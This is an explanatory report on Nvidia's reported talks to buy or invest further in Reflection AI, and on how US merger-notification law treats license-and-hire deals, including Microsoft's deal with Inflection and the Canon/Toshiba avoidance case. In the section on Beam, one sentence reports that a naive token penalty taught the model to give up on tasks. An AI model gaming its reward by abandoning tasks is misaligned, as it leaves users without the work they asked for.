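# Nvidia's talks with Reflection AI and the antitrust treatment of license-and-hire deals

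## What did Nvidia and Reflection AI reportedly discuss?

On Saturday 10 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the startup Reflection AI or invest more in it. The newspaper cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Nvidia is the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models. Reflection, a New York company, builds open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can download and run them. Nvidia already owned part of Reflection. According to Reuters' same-day summary of the article, *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), the talks were at an early stage and could still fail, but an agreement could come within weeks.

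There was no single proposal on the table. Summaries of the article by Reuters, by Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, and by Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, together give four possibilities:

- Nvidia buys Reflection outright.
- Nvidia hires Reflection's staff and licenses its technology, without buying the company.
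- Nvidia raises its existing stake.
- Nvidia supplies Reflection with more chips or computing power.

A larger stake and a larger supply of chips may be parts of one package. Riley writes that the chips would come "possibly alongside" the new shares, while Constantin lists the two as alternatives.

The Financial Times called the hiring and licensing option an "acqui-hire". Journalists and regulators use that word for any deal made mainly to obtain staff, including the ordinary purchase of a small company for its engineers. The more exact term "license-and-hire deal" means that a company hires a startup's key staff and pays to license its technology but does not buy the startup, which continues as a separate legal entity. Nvidia had recently agreed to both a licensing deal, with the chip startup Groq in December 2025, and an acquisition, of the AI model hosting site Hugging Face in September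 2026.

The choice between the two routes matters because of merger review, in which a competition authority examines whether a deal would harm competition. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share this work. An in-depth review can delay a purchase for many months, and it can end with the government suing to block it.

According to the Financial Times, a license-and-hire deal might avoid a lengthy review. Some other accounts state this more strongly. Reuters wrote "potentially avoiding" and Constantin wrote that the route "could" avoid review, but Riley wrote that it "would likely" do so. The Chinese-language article *黄仁勋要“亲自下场”？* (卜) presents avoiding review as the plain result of the structure. Neither Nvidia nor Reflection has said that it wants to avoid a review, and the reports do not quote anyone at either company giving that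 as a reason for the structure.

### How firm the reports are

Bloomberg had a source of its own, and that person gave a narrower account. As Constantin relays it, Nvidia was discussing a bigger investment in Reflection or an offer of computing power, the discussions were early, and the two sides had not agreed terms. A purchase does not appear in this account, and neither does a license-and-hire deal. (The article by 卜 does put the license-and-hire option in the mouth of Bloomberg's source, but it runs the two news organizations' reports together in one passage, and Constantin keeps them apart.)

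The two accounts are compatible, since Bloomberg's source may have known only part of the story or may have been describing the option that was furthest along. Bloomberg and the Financial Times, each with its own sourcing, reported talks about more money or more computing power. Only the Financial Times had its own sourcing for talks about an outright purchase or a license-and-hire deal, the two options that raise the harder antitrust questions.

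Neither company has confirmed or denied the report. Reuters first said that it could not immediately verify the report and that neither company had responded outside business hours. By the 11 October version of its story, Reflection had declined to comment and Nvidia still had not responded.

As of 5 December 2026, there were no known reports that Nvidia and Reflection AI had signed a deal or that their talks had collapsed. The Financial Times had written eight weeks earlier that an agreement could come in "the coming weeks". The lack of news is about as consistent with stalled talks as with slow ones, so the latest known position is still that of mid-October, when the talks were at an early stage and the companies had not agreed on terms.

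### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, former researchers at Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in March 2024. Laskin is chief executive and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). The company spent its first year out of public view, working on coding agents, AI systems that carry out software tasks with little supervision. Its main product from that period, according to the research firm Sacra, was Asimov, an agent that helps engineers understand large bodies of existing code.

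In October 2025 Reflection AI changed direction and began to present itself as America's open-weight laboratory, an answer to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts Reflection's headcount at about 230, up from roughly 60 in the fall of 2025. That is a small staff for a company valued in the tens of billions, and in a license-and-hire deal those employees would be a large part of what Nvidia was paying for.

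Sources disagree about Reflection's valuation. Nvidia led a $2 billion funding round in October 2025 that valued the company at $8 billion. In April 2026 Laskin spoke to the broadcaster CNBC about a further round at a "pre-money" valuation of $25 billion, meaning the company's value before the new money is added. Reuters took him to mean that Reflection was still raising this money, but Riley, citing the same interview, wrote that the round had closed. In July, Constantin (2026) still gave the valuation as about $8 billion in *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, and treated $25 billion as a figure the company was seeking.

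Sacra and FutureSearch both say the round raised about $2.5 billion in March 2026, which would value the company at $27.5 billion including the new money. Both also put Reflection's total fundraising at about $4.6 billion, a figure that must include the March round, so the round probably closed. But neither cites a company announcement, so it is safer to describe $25 billion as the valuation Reflection was seeking.

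The Financial Times puts Nvidia's investment in Reflection at $800 million. Nvidia is reportedly one of Reflection's largest shareholders, so any deal would be between Nvidia and a startup it already partly owns.

### Beam

Reflection unveiled its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 as a preview with early access, five days before the Financial Times article. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reported that the company published the weights on 16 October. The public therefore could not yet download Reflection's main product when news of the talks broke. Several reports say, not quite accurately, that Reflection released the model on 5 October.

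Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its selling point is low cost. Customers pay by the token, so Reflection tried to reduce the number of tokens Beam needs for a task. It trained Beam by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results, and added a penalty for unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that a naive version of the penalty teaches the model not to solve the task, because giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection addressed this by having Beam make more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks, on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

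Beam is competitive but not leading. Forlini noted that Beam performed level with GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests, but the Beijing company Z.ai released that model in July and had replaced it by August. Beam scores below the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a command line. FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 30 on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. That was tenth among open-weight models and sixteen points behind the leader at the time, MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

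Reflection published Beam under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone, including Nvidia, use, modify and sell the model without paying. A paid license to Reflection's technology would therefore have to cover something other than Beam's published weights, such as training methods, internal software or unreleased models. None of the reports specifies what it would cover.

### The computing contracts

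Reflection rents its computing power, and the costs are very large relative to its funding. In June 2026 it signed a contract with SpaceX for capacity at the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) gives the terms as $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, after an initial ramp-up period. Forty-two months at that rate come to $6.3 billion, the figure in most headlines. That figure is better read as a maximum because, according to FutureSearch, either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. In July Reflection signed another contract with Nebius, a cloud provider based in Amsterdam, worth more than $1 billion and also running through 2029.

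The SpaceX payments alone amount to $1.8 billion a year, while Reflection has raised roughly $4.6 billion in total. Revenue will not close that gap soon, as FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection's annualized revenue will reach $60 million by the end of 2027. Reflection clearly could use more capital or cheaper computing power, so the two options that Bloomberg's source described are plausible. That need doesn't show whether its founders and investors would rather sell.

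Both contracts are for Nvidia's GB300 chips. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, observed that in the SpaceX contract Nvidia is both an investor in the customer and the maker of the hardware the customer rents. Nvidia has the same two roles in the Nebius contract, and it has also invested in Nebius.

### What Nvidia and the US government want from Reflection

Nvidia's interest goes beyond selling chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has for years promoted what he calls the "AI factory", in which an institution combines its own data, an open model and its own hardware to build a private AI system. Reflection's long-term goal is to sell such systems, and it has begun testing the idea with the Shinsegae Group in South Korea, according to *A powerful new model from startup Reflection* (Olson, 2026). Nvidia, which has invested in Reflection and makes the chips it depends on,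 also competes with it by publishing open-weight models under the name Nemotron. In early October Nemotron was the most used American model on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models.

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. The Trump administration wants Reflection to rival cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, the Financial Times reported, and the administration's AI Action Plan calls for leading American open models. Olson wrote that banks and the Pentagon are reluctant to use Chinese models because of the security risks. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) likewise presents Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models.

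The government has backed Reflection with agreements, though not yet, as far as is known, with much money. In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply its models to the Department of Energy and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The first agreement covers 17 national laboratories, and the second covers classified military networks. FutureSearch describes both as memoranda with no price attached. In August the White House also finalized an exemption for American open-weight models from a security review before release. The exemption does not affect merger review or other antitrust law.

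Reflection is also connected to the administration through one of its shareholders, 1789 Capital, an investment firm in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

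## How does a license-and-hire deal work?

Lawyers worked out the basic form of the license-and-hire deal well before the AI boom. In the Latham & Watkins podcast episode *Demystifying the Tech Acquihire Wave*, Greg Roussel, a partner at the law firm, dates the idea to about 2009. A client wanted the engineers of a startup that was running out of money and, as he recalls, had no product yet. Roussel asked why the client needed to buy the company when it could hire the team and still pay the shareholders something.

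Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 took the same form but involved a much more valuable company. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded Inflection two years earlier. It made a chatbot called Pi, and investors had valued it at $4 billion. Amazon and Google soon made similar deals. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) calls them "reverse acquihires". *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls them "pracquisitions", because each is practically an acquisition.

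### The contracts

The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection and cleared it. Its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the fullest public record of the contracts. It lists the main agreements but omits the sums.

Microsoft and Suleyman had apparently been talking for months, according to Fortune (2024), but the paperwork went quickly. The letter of intent is dated 1 March and a presentation to Microsoft's board 12 March. Microsoft announced the deal on 19 March.

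Before making the job offers, Microsoft required Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims against it over the hiring. The other contracts also depended on this waiver. Without one, a company that hires away most of a startup's staff risks a lawsuit from the startup or its investors.

Microsoft then made individual offers to Inflection's staff. Those who accepted resigned and signed new contracts with Microsoft. Suleyman became chief executive of a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft told the regulator that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance and that it had set no minimum number of acceptances. Nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees moved to Microsoft.

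The license covered all of Inflection's existing intellectual property for developing models and chatbots. It was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned the technology and could use it or license it to others. That freedom may be worth little. Hutchinson points out that the technology loses much of its value without the engineers who built it, and the Competition and Markets Authority found that AI products quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing them.

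Microsoft also helped keep the remaining company running. It enlarged an existing credit line and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also had a team of former Inflection employees provide engineering support during a transition period.

### Why pay for a license?

A license protects the hired engineers and their new employer, because the engineers inevitably bring some knowledge that belongs to the startup. Roussel warns that a competitor could otherwise buy the remaining company, including its intellectual property, and sue the firm that hired the team. Microsoft gave the UK regulator a similar reason for its license.

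The license can also have ordinary commercial value. Under its license, Microsoft could sell access to Inflection's model through its Azure cloud service over several years, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*.

Finally, a license fee gets money to the investors. Hutchinson argues that it in effect buys off claims they might otherwise bring against the founders and directors for neglecting investors' interests. The board can present the deal as a genuine sale of rights.

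This last purpose probably explains much of the price in Inflection's case. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, and it told the regulator that it did not want a second chatbot. Inflection told its investors that the license would more than repay them, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported for The Information.

### Where Microsoft's money went

Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) cited an unnamed source for the license fee and the $30 million waiver. Microsoft and Inflection later confirmed the license fee to Fast Company, which put the waiver at $33 million. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reported the credit line.

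| Payment | Amount | Who received it | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| License fee | $620 million | Inflection | Use of Inflection's technology and the right to sell access to its models |
| Waiver fee | About $30 million | Inflection | A promise not to sue over the hiring |
| Credit line | $140 million | Inflection, as a loan | Funds for Inflection's operations, including Microsoft services |
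| Salaries, bonuses and Microsoft shares | Undisclosed | The hired staff | Their work at Microsoft |

A source with direct knowledge told Fast Company that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion, including staff pay. The split between pay and other payments matters because shareholders as a group benefit only from money that goes to the startup. Suleyman's package took account of his Inflection shares and included Microsoft stock that vests over ten years. Microsoft could therefore use pay to compensate a founder for the lost potential of his shares, without giving the other shareholders the same compensation.

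Inflection promised its first-round investors $1.50 for every dollar they had put in, and its second-round investors $1.10. The rounds had raised $225 million and $1.3 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Paying investors at those rates would cost about $338 million and $1.43 billion, a total of nearly $1.8 billion. Microsoft's $650 million would cover little more than a third of that.

*Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Inflection would also draw on its cash on hand. Even so, the published figures are hard to reconcile. An internal document seen by Fast Company put the expected cost of buying back shares at only $380 million, close to the cost of repaying the first round alone. The document may have left out later investors, or some of them may not have taken cash. Accounts also differ on whether investors gave up their shares.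 Fast Company describes a buyback, while Maginative reported that investors kept equity in the startup.

These were respectable returns over a short period. Hutchinson cites an estimate of 25% a year for the first round and 14% for the second. But the second-round investors had paid a price that assumed much faster growth, which the team's departure made unlikely. The outcome is close to what Coyle and Polsky (2013) predicted in *Acqui-hiring*, that giving investors their money back would become the norm in talent deals.

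If a Reflection deal followed the same pattern, returning only what investors have put into the company would take about $4.6 billion, less whatever cash Reflection could contribute. Nvidia, as a shareholder, would receive some of that money. Anyone who invested at the reported $25 billion valuation would probably be the most disappointed.

### What happened to Inflection

Inflection stayed in business after the deal but switched from consumers to business customers, whom it had barely begun to serve before. Sean White, formerly of Mozilla, became chief executive on the day of the announcement, and Hoffman stayed on as a director.

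Inflection also had more computing capacity than its small remaining staff needed. Bloomberg reported that it was trying to offload some of this capacity and wanted a partial refund from its cloud provider, CoreWeave. In August 2024 Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its processors, and it let users export their conversations.

How much Inflection lost in the deal depends on how well it would have done otherwise. Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* describes a rising company with more than a million users and ample funding. But Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an effective business model. The UK regulator, which had access to internal documents, found that Pi had a very small share of chatbot use and had struggled to increase or keep its users. The regulator's evidence is stronger, and it suggests that the $4 billion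 valuation was already out of date.

### Comparison with a purchase or an investment

The more familiar options for a company that wants a startup's people or technology are to buy its shares, buy selected assets or take a minority stake.

| Structure | Who owns the startup afterwards | Who bears its debts and legal risks | Who receives the money | When staff can start work for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
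| Share purchase | The buyer | The startup, now owned by the buyer | All shareholders | After the deal closes |
| Asset purchase | Its existing shareholders | The startup, except for liabilities the buyer takes on | The startup, which can then pay its shareholders | Usually after the deal closes |
| Minority investment | Its existing shareholders and the investor | The startup | The startup if it issues new shares, or the sellers of existing ones | They stay at the startup |
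| License-and-hire deal | Its existing shareholders | The remaining company | The remaining company, and the hired staff through their pay | As soon as their new contracts allow |

How a deal treats debts would matter for Reflection because of its computing contract with SpaceX. If Nvidia bought Reflection's shares, it would own the company that owes the monthly payments. After a license-and-hire deal, Reflection would still owe the payments but would have fewer engineers to use the computing capacity. It could try to renegotiate the contract or give notice to end it.

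A license-and-hire deal most closely resembles an asset purchase, since in both cases the buyer does not acquire the company itself. But an asset purchase transfers ownership, so the buyer must check whether each contract it wants can be transferred without the other party's consent. Chief Executive's *The Art Of The Acqui-Hire* warns that obtaining consents can be slow and expensive. A license leaves ownership and most contracts with the original company.

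Companies can also combine the structures. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a startup that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive. Broughman and colleagues write that most of the money was to go to Scale's shareholders as a dividend. Such a deal is formally a minority investment, but the investor also gets the startup's leader and existing shareholders get a large payout.

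### Motives other than antitrust

Speed is the most obvious attraction. Roussel contrasts a 100-page merger agreement with a hiring agreement of about seven pages, with perhaps five points to discuss. The engineers can start work before lawyers on a conventional purchase would have exchanged a revised draft. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* says that the new employer can integrate staff in weeks, whereas a merger can take months or years.

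The structure also lets the hiring company choose which employees to hire and how much to pay each one. In a share purchase, an employee's payout depends largely on how many shares they own. Roussel says some engineers are worth $100 million to a buyer and others half a million, and individual pay can reflect that difference. Microsoft hired nearly everyone from Inflection, but Google hired only about thirty people from the chatbot startup Character.AI in August 2024.

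Avoiding the startup's liabilities is another motive. Roussel mentions a court case in which his client had hired a team without taking any assets or even a license. The court found that the client could not inherit the startup's liabilities. That ruling is a weaker guide to the large AI deals, which usually include a license.

Sometimes the buyer does not want the rest of the company. Microsoft told the UK regulator that it had no use for Pi's users or brand because it had already built its own assistant, Copilot. The regulator found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some pointed to additional motives, which the published decision omits.

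The structure also has a tax disadvantage. The startup owes tax on the license fee, and its shareholders may owe tax again when they receive the proceeds. In a share sale, generally only the shareholders owe tax on the price. Roussel calls the pure hiring structure "very, very tax inefficient" for large sums. A startup with past losses may owe less, and investors who only get their money back may owe nothing.

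Broughman and colleagues argue that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta structured the largest deals this way to get around antitrust law, not to save time or money. The startups were not about to close, they write, and the deals were large enough to justify the cost of a formal purchase. They also cite a New York Times report that executives at Meta and Scale AI worried about attracting regulators' attention.

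Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, disagrees in *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an article in his newsletter Competition on the Merits. He thinks the main business benefit is a fast and certain closing, and that most companies would choose the structure for that reason.

The two explanations overlap because merger review is part of what makes a large purchase slow and uncertain. A company that wants speed therefore also has a reason to avoid review. The report about Meta and Scale is direct evidence of an antitrust motive in that deal, but it does not establish the motive in the others.

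### Employees who are not hired

Startups often pay employees partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Options vest, or become usable, over time, commonly starting after a year of work (the "cliff"). According to Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, most agreements speed up vesting if another company acquires the startup. A license-and-hire deal may not trigger that clause because it is not formally an acquisition. If the startup then distributes the license fee as a dividend, the money goes to shareholders, and employees with unvested options can miss out.

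Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025 made this risk widely known. The deal excluded about 250 employees, according to Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025). Walker (2025), in *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*, reported that employees with vested shares would be paid but that most of the workforce had not yet reached the one-year vesting cliff. The employees' recovery depended on a second buyer, the startup Cognition, which bought what was left of Windsurf, waived the cliffs and accelerated vesting (AIwire, 2025).

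Employees with vested shares can still lose out, because the company they partly own has lost its founders and best-known engineers and is less likely to reach a profitable sale or stock market listing. Fridman writes that these deals often wipe out the equity of those who stay.

The people who negotiate the deal may also have a conflict of interest. Each dollar shifted from the license fee to staff pay benefits the people being hired at the expense of shareholders as a whole. Founders often sit on the startup's board, and the National Law Review warns that directors joining the buyer may favor their own pay packages when they approve the terms. Few Inflection employees were left at a disadvantage, because nearly all of them moved to Microsoft. At Reflection, the number left at a disadvantage would depend largely on how many of its roughly 230 employees Nvidia hired.

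## When does US law require a deal to be notified in advance?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies to notify the FTC and the DOJ of large acquisitions before they close. Before 1976, the agencies usually had to challenge a merger after the companies had combined, when separating them was slow and difficult.

Companies have completed license-and-hire deals without notifying the agencies, though several were large enough to require notification if they had been ordinary purchases. The legal argument for not notifying depends on what "acquire" and "assets" mean in the Act.

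### Thresholds and waiting periods

The Act covers acquisitions of assets and of voting securities, which are mainly shares that let their holders vote for directors. Judge Edwards (2015) pointed out in *Pharmaceutical Research v. FTC* that the Act does not define "acquire" or "asset". Congress let the FTC define the Act's terms by regulation if the head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division agrees.

An acquisition also has to meet size thresholds, which the FTC adjusts every year in line with gross national product. Its *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* gives the 2026 figures, which took effect on 17 February.

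| Value of what the buyer will hold | Must the companies notify? |
|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Generally only if the larger party's sales or assets reach $267.8 million and the smaller party's reach $26.8 million |
| More than $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the parties, unless an exemption applies |

The middle row follows the summary in Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds*. The statute itself is a little more detailed.

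The thresholds apply to what the buyer will hold as a result of the deal, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds Announced* (2026). A shareholder that adds to its stake must therefore count the voting shares it already owns. Assets are valued at their price or fair market value, whichever is higher.

The buyer and seller must both file a notification, and the buyer pays a fee that rises to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more. They must then wait, normally for 30 days, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026). Either agency may conduct the preliminary review. The agencies then agree which one will investigate, and that agency decides whether to issue a "second request", according to the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2024).

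A second request is a demand for more documents and data. The companies cannot close the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and gathering the material can take months. The length of a serious review therefore depends much more on the second request than on the first 30 days.

If the waiting period ends and neither agency has gone to court, the companies may complete the deal without the agencies' approval. To stop them, an agency has to persuade a judge to issue an injunction.

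### Why companies do not file

Companies that use the license-and-hire structure consider the license and the hiring separately. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains the reasoning. The FTC's Premerger Notification Office, which administers the filing rules, has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset under those rules, however much the licensee pays. The rules don't cover hiring either, even of a startup's most important staff. If neither part is an acquisition, the companies don't have to notify the deal.

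The FTC regards an exclusive patent license as equivalent to a purchase because it gives the licensee the same power as the patent's owner to stop everyone else from using the invention commercially (Federal Register, 2013). The licensee can even stop the owner from using it. A non-exclusive license doesn't give the licensee this power.

On this reading, Microsoft did not have to notify regulators of its $620 million license from Inflection, although the sum was several times the filing threshold. It also did not have to notify them of its hiring of nearly all of Inflection's staff, because Inflection did not own its employees and could not have sold them.

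This reading is respectable, and companies have relied on it openly, but it rests on the position of FTC staff rather than the text of the statute, and staff can change their position. They withdrew a 2003 interpretation that had excluded special dividends from the rule against avoiding notification. They could also revise their view of non-exclusive licenses, though penalizing companies for deals made under the old advice would be hard to justify.

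### Licenses that are exclusive in practice

In their 2017 guidelines on intellectual property, the FTC and the DOJ wrote that they would apply merger analysis to a nominally non-exclusive license if circumstances showed it to be "exclusive in fact". A footnote extends this to licenses that fall outside the traditional definition of exclusive but in substance transfer intellectual property rights and raise the same concern about competition.

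One could argue that the license in a license-and-hire deal is exclusive in fact because nobody else wants the technology once the engineers who understand it have left. Inflection fits this argument fairly well, since it turned away from its consumer chatbot after the deal. Fridman suggests that a court could infer from this that Microsoft had become the technology's true owner. Even HSF Kramer, which defends the structure, accepts that a license could be exclusive in fact if the startup still exists legally but effectively dissolves after granting it.

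Most of the known deals are less extreme. A license can be available to competitors even if none of them wants it, and Inflection did remain in business. Companies also have to decide before closing whether to file, but much of the evidence about whether a license is exclusive in practice, such as a change in the startup's business, appears only afterwards.

The 2017 guidelines also support mandatory filing less strongly than Fridman implies. The passages she quotes cover how the agencies analyze a license's effect on competition, not when companies must file, although exclusivity matters to both questions.

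Fridman advises regulators not to focus on the license, because companies could restructure the payment. If the license had triggered a filing, Microsoft could have paid less for it and more for Inflection's promise not to sue.

### The pharmaceutical patent rule

The FTC has changed its filing rules before because an industry changed how it wrote its licenses. For years its staff treated a patent license as an acquisition only if it gave the licensee exclusive rights to "make, use, and sell" the product. Drug companies then began granting licenses in which the patent owner kept the right to manufacture, but only on the licensee's behalf. Under the old test these licenses did not need a filing, even though only the licensee could exploit the patent commercially.

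In 2013 the FTC adopted 16 CFR 801.2(g), a regulation that covers any transfer of "all commercially significant rights" to a pharmaceutical patent. A license can meet that test even if the patent owner keeps the right to manufacture for the licensee, or to help it develop and market the drug. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in 2015.

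The regulation covers a license only if the licensee alone can use the patent commercially, at least for a particular group of diseases or a particular condition. The FTC said in the same notice that a co-exclusive license, under which more than one company holds the rights, would not need a filing. An ordinary non-exclusive license is even further from meeting this test. Fridman therefore goes too far in concluding from the case that a transfer of rights "need not be exclusive" to be an asset acquisition.

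Other parts of the episode help her more. The FTC said in a footnote that the regulation did not limit the "much broader definition" of an asset in other contexts. The court also held that the FTC may write a rule for a single industry. All 66 exclusive patent licenses filed with the agency in the five years to the end of 2012 were for pharmaceuticals, and the court accepted that the agency could address the problem where it had found it. The FTC could use the same reasoning to defend a rule that applied only to AI companies.

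The ruling does not settle how broadly the FTC can define "asset". As Edwards emphasized, PhRMA objected only to the focus on one industry. It did not dispute that the licenses were asset acquisitions, so the court did not have to decide that point.

The court also applied the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Fridman acknowledges that a court might now reach a different result on the pharmaceutical rule.

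*Loper Bright* probably weakens the FTC's definitions under the HSR Act less than it weakens many other regulations, because the Supreme Court recognized that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and the Act says that the FTC may "define the terms used in this section". A judge would still have to decide whether a new definition stayed within that power. A formal regulation that defined "asset" to include certain license-and-hire deals would have a better chance of surviving in court than a new staff interpretation, because Congress required the FTC to define terms through public rulemaking.

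### Fridman's argument that know-how is an asset

Fridman, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposes a way to treat these deals as notifiable that does not depend on the license. She argues that an AI startup's most valuable asset is what its staff know about building and running its systems, and that a large company acquires this know-how if it hires the staff and also pays the startup. She treats the employees as the means of transferring the asset, not as assets themselves.

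Her main evidence comes from divestiture orders, in which a court or the FTC requires merging companies to sell part of their business to preserve competition. The DOJ's 2020 manual on remedies calls for the sale of all the assets, "tangible and intangible", that the purchaser needs to compete. Orders involving Bayer, Anheuser-Busch and the cinema chain AMC listed know-how among the assets to be sold. A 2019 order involving US Foods defined "business information" to include employees' unwritten knowledge.

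In several of these cases, the merging companies had agreed to the terms and told the court they could carry out the sale. Fridman reasons that if companies can sell know-how under an order, they can also acquire it in other deals.

This shows that the agencies and large companies regard know-how as something a business can transfer, but not that the HSR Act requires a filing whenever know-how moves. The parties to a settlement can agree to hand over whatever will restore competition, including things that would not need a filing on their own. Know-how in a divestiture usually comes with a factory, a brand or customers. Fridman concedes that no divestiture order has defined the employees themselves as assets.

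An FTC staff letter from 1990, which she mentions only in a footnote, may be better evidence because it deals directly with the HSR Act. The companies had restructured a deal so that the buyer would acquire only intangible assets, including trade secrets, know-how and goodwill. The staff agreed that the Act still covered the deal. But the seller was transferring a whole collection of business assets, and the letter does not establish that know-how would count by itself when employees take it with them to a new employer.

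Ownership is a further difficulty, because the Act covers the acquisition of another person's assets. An engineer's general skill belongs to the engineer, who can take it to a new job. A startup does own its trade secrets, however, and the payment to the startup and its promise not to sue support Fridman's argument, because they suggest that the new employer is getting something it could not safely obtain by hiring alone.

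She also argues that the payments are too large to be ordinary license fees. She compares them with AI licensing deals of $500,000 to $50 million a year and with the record up-front fee for a pharmaceutical license as of 2018, which was $240 million. She notes that the AI figures come from licenses for data, not for software or models. She also says that the pharmaceutical record is about a third of the lowest payment in the license-and-hire deals, but this overlooks the $380 million that, by her own account, Amazon paid the robotics startup Covariant. The payments are still unusually large, which supports the view that the companies were buying more than a license. It does not necessarily show that the rest of what they bought was an "asset" in the legal sense.

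Fridman does not want every group of job changes to need a filing. She proposes that regulators consider three factors:

- The total amount that the large company pays the startup, whether the contract calls it a license fee, a waiver fee or something else. She suggests that a higher threshold than the usual one may be appropriate.
- The share of the workforce that moves, how important those people are, and whether enough know-how stays behind for the startup to compete.
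- Whether the large company takes over the startup's previous business. Signs of this include acquiring other key assets and a major change in what the startup does afterwards.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection fits all three. Google's deal with Character.AI is harder to classify, because Google paid much more but hired only about thirty people.

#### Objections

One objection to a filing requirement is that it could slow hiring and discourage some offers. Competition for workers is normally good: when a large company offers an engineer more money, the engineer benefits and other employers may have to raise pay. Fridman replies that her proposal would not apply to hiring without a large payment to the startup, and that a review is not a ban. The agencies might clear most of these deals, perhaps all.

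Her reply addresses ordinary recruitment but not the harm caused by delay. Employees might spend months unsure where they would work, and some would probably leave. But reviewing a conventional merger causes the same problem, and Congress accepted that when it passed the HSR Act.

The other objection is that the boundaries are unclear. Know-how has no registration or title document, and a company needs to know before closing whether it must file. Fridman agrees that the rules should be clear and narrow, but some of her suggestions would make them less so. She opposes exempting deals that involve less than a minimum percentage of staff, because a handful of people can be worth billions. Her third factor depends partly on what the startup does after the deal. These considerations would help an investigator reviewing a past deal, but the FTC would have to turn them into firmer tests before companies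 could apply them in advance.

Her payment test would count money paid to the startup but not to the people hired, so a company could also try to avoid it by shifting money from the startup to the employees' pay. The startup's investors would then receive less and have more reason to object, which limits how much money a company could shift.

### The anti-avoidance rule

Under the FTC rule *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (16 CFR 801.90, 2010), the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act's requirements and apply the Act to the deal's substance.

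The best-known recent case concerns Canon's purchase of a medical equipment subsidiary from Toshiba in 2016. Toshiba had overstated its profits by billions of dollars and needed to record the proceeds of a sale by 31 March, the end of its financial year. There was not enough time for the usual merger reviews. The complaint reproduced in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) describes how the companies got around this:

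1. Toshiba reorganized the subsidiary's shares into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and options to acquire almost 135 million ordinary shares.
2. Canon paid $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options. It could not get the money back even if a competition authority later stopped it from using the options.
3. MS Holding, a company created for the deal, bought the 20 voting shares for about $900.
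4. In December 2016, after obtaining antitrust clearance, Canon used its options at a total cost of about one dollar. The subsidiary then bought out MS Holding at a fixed price.

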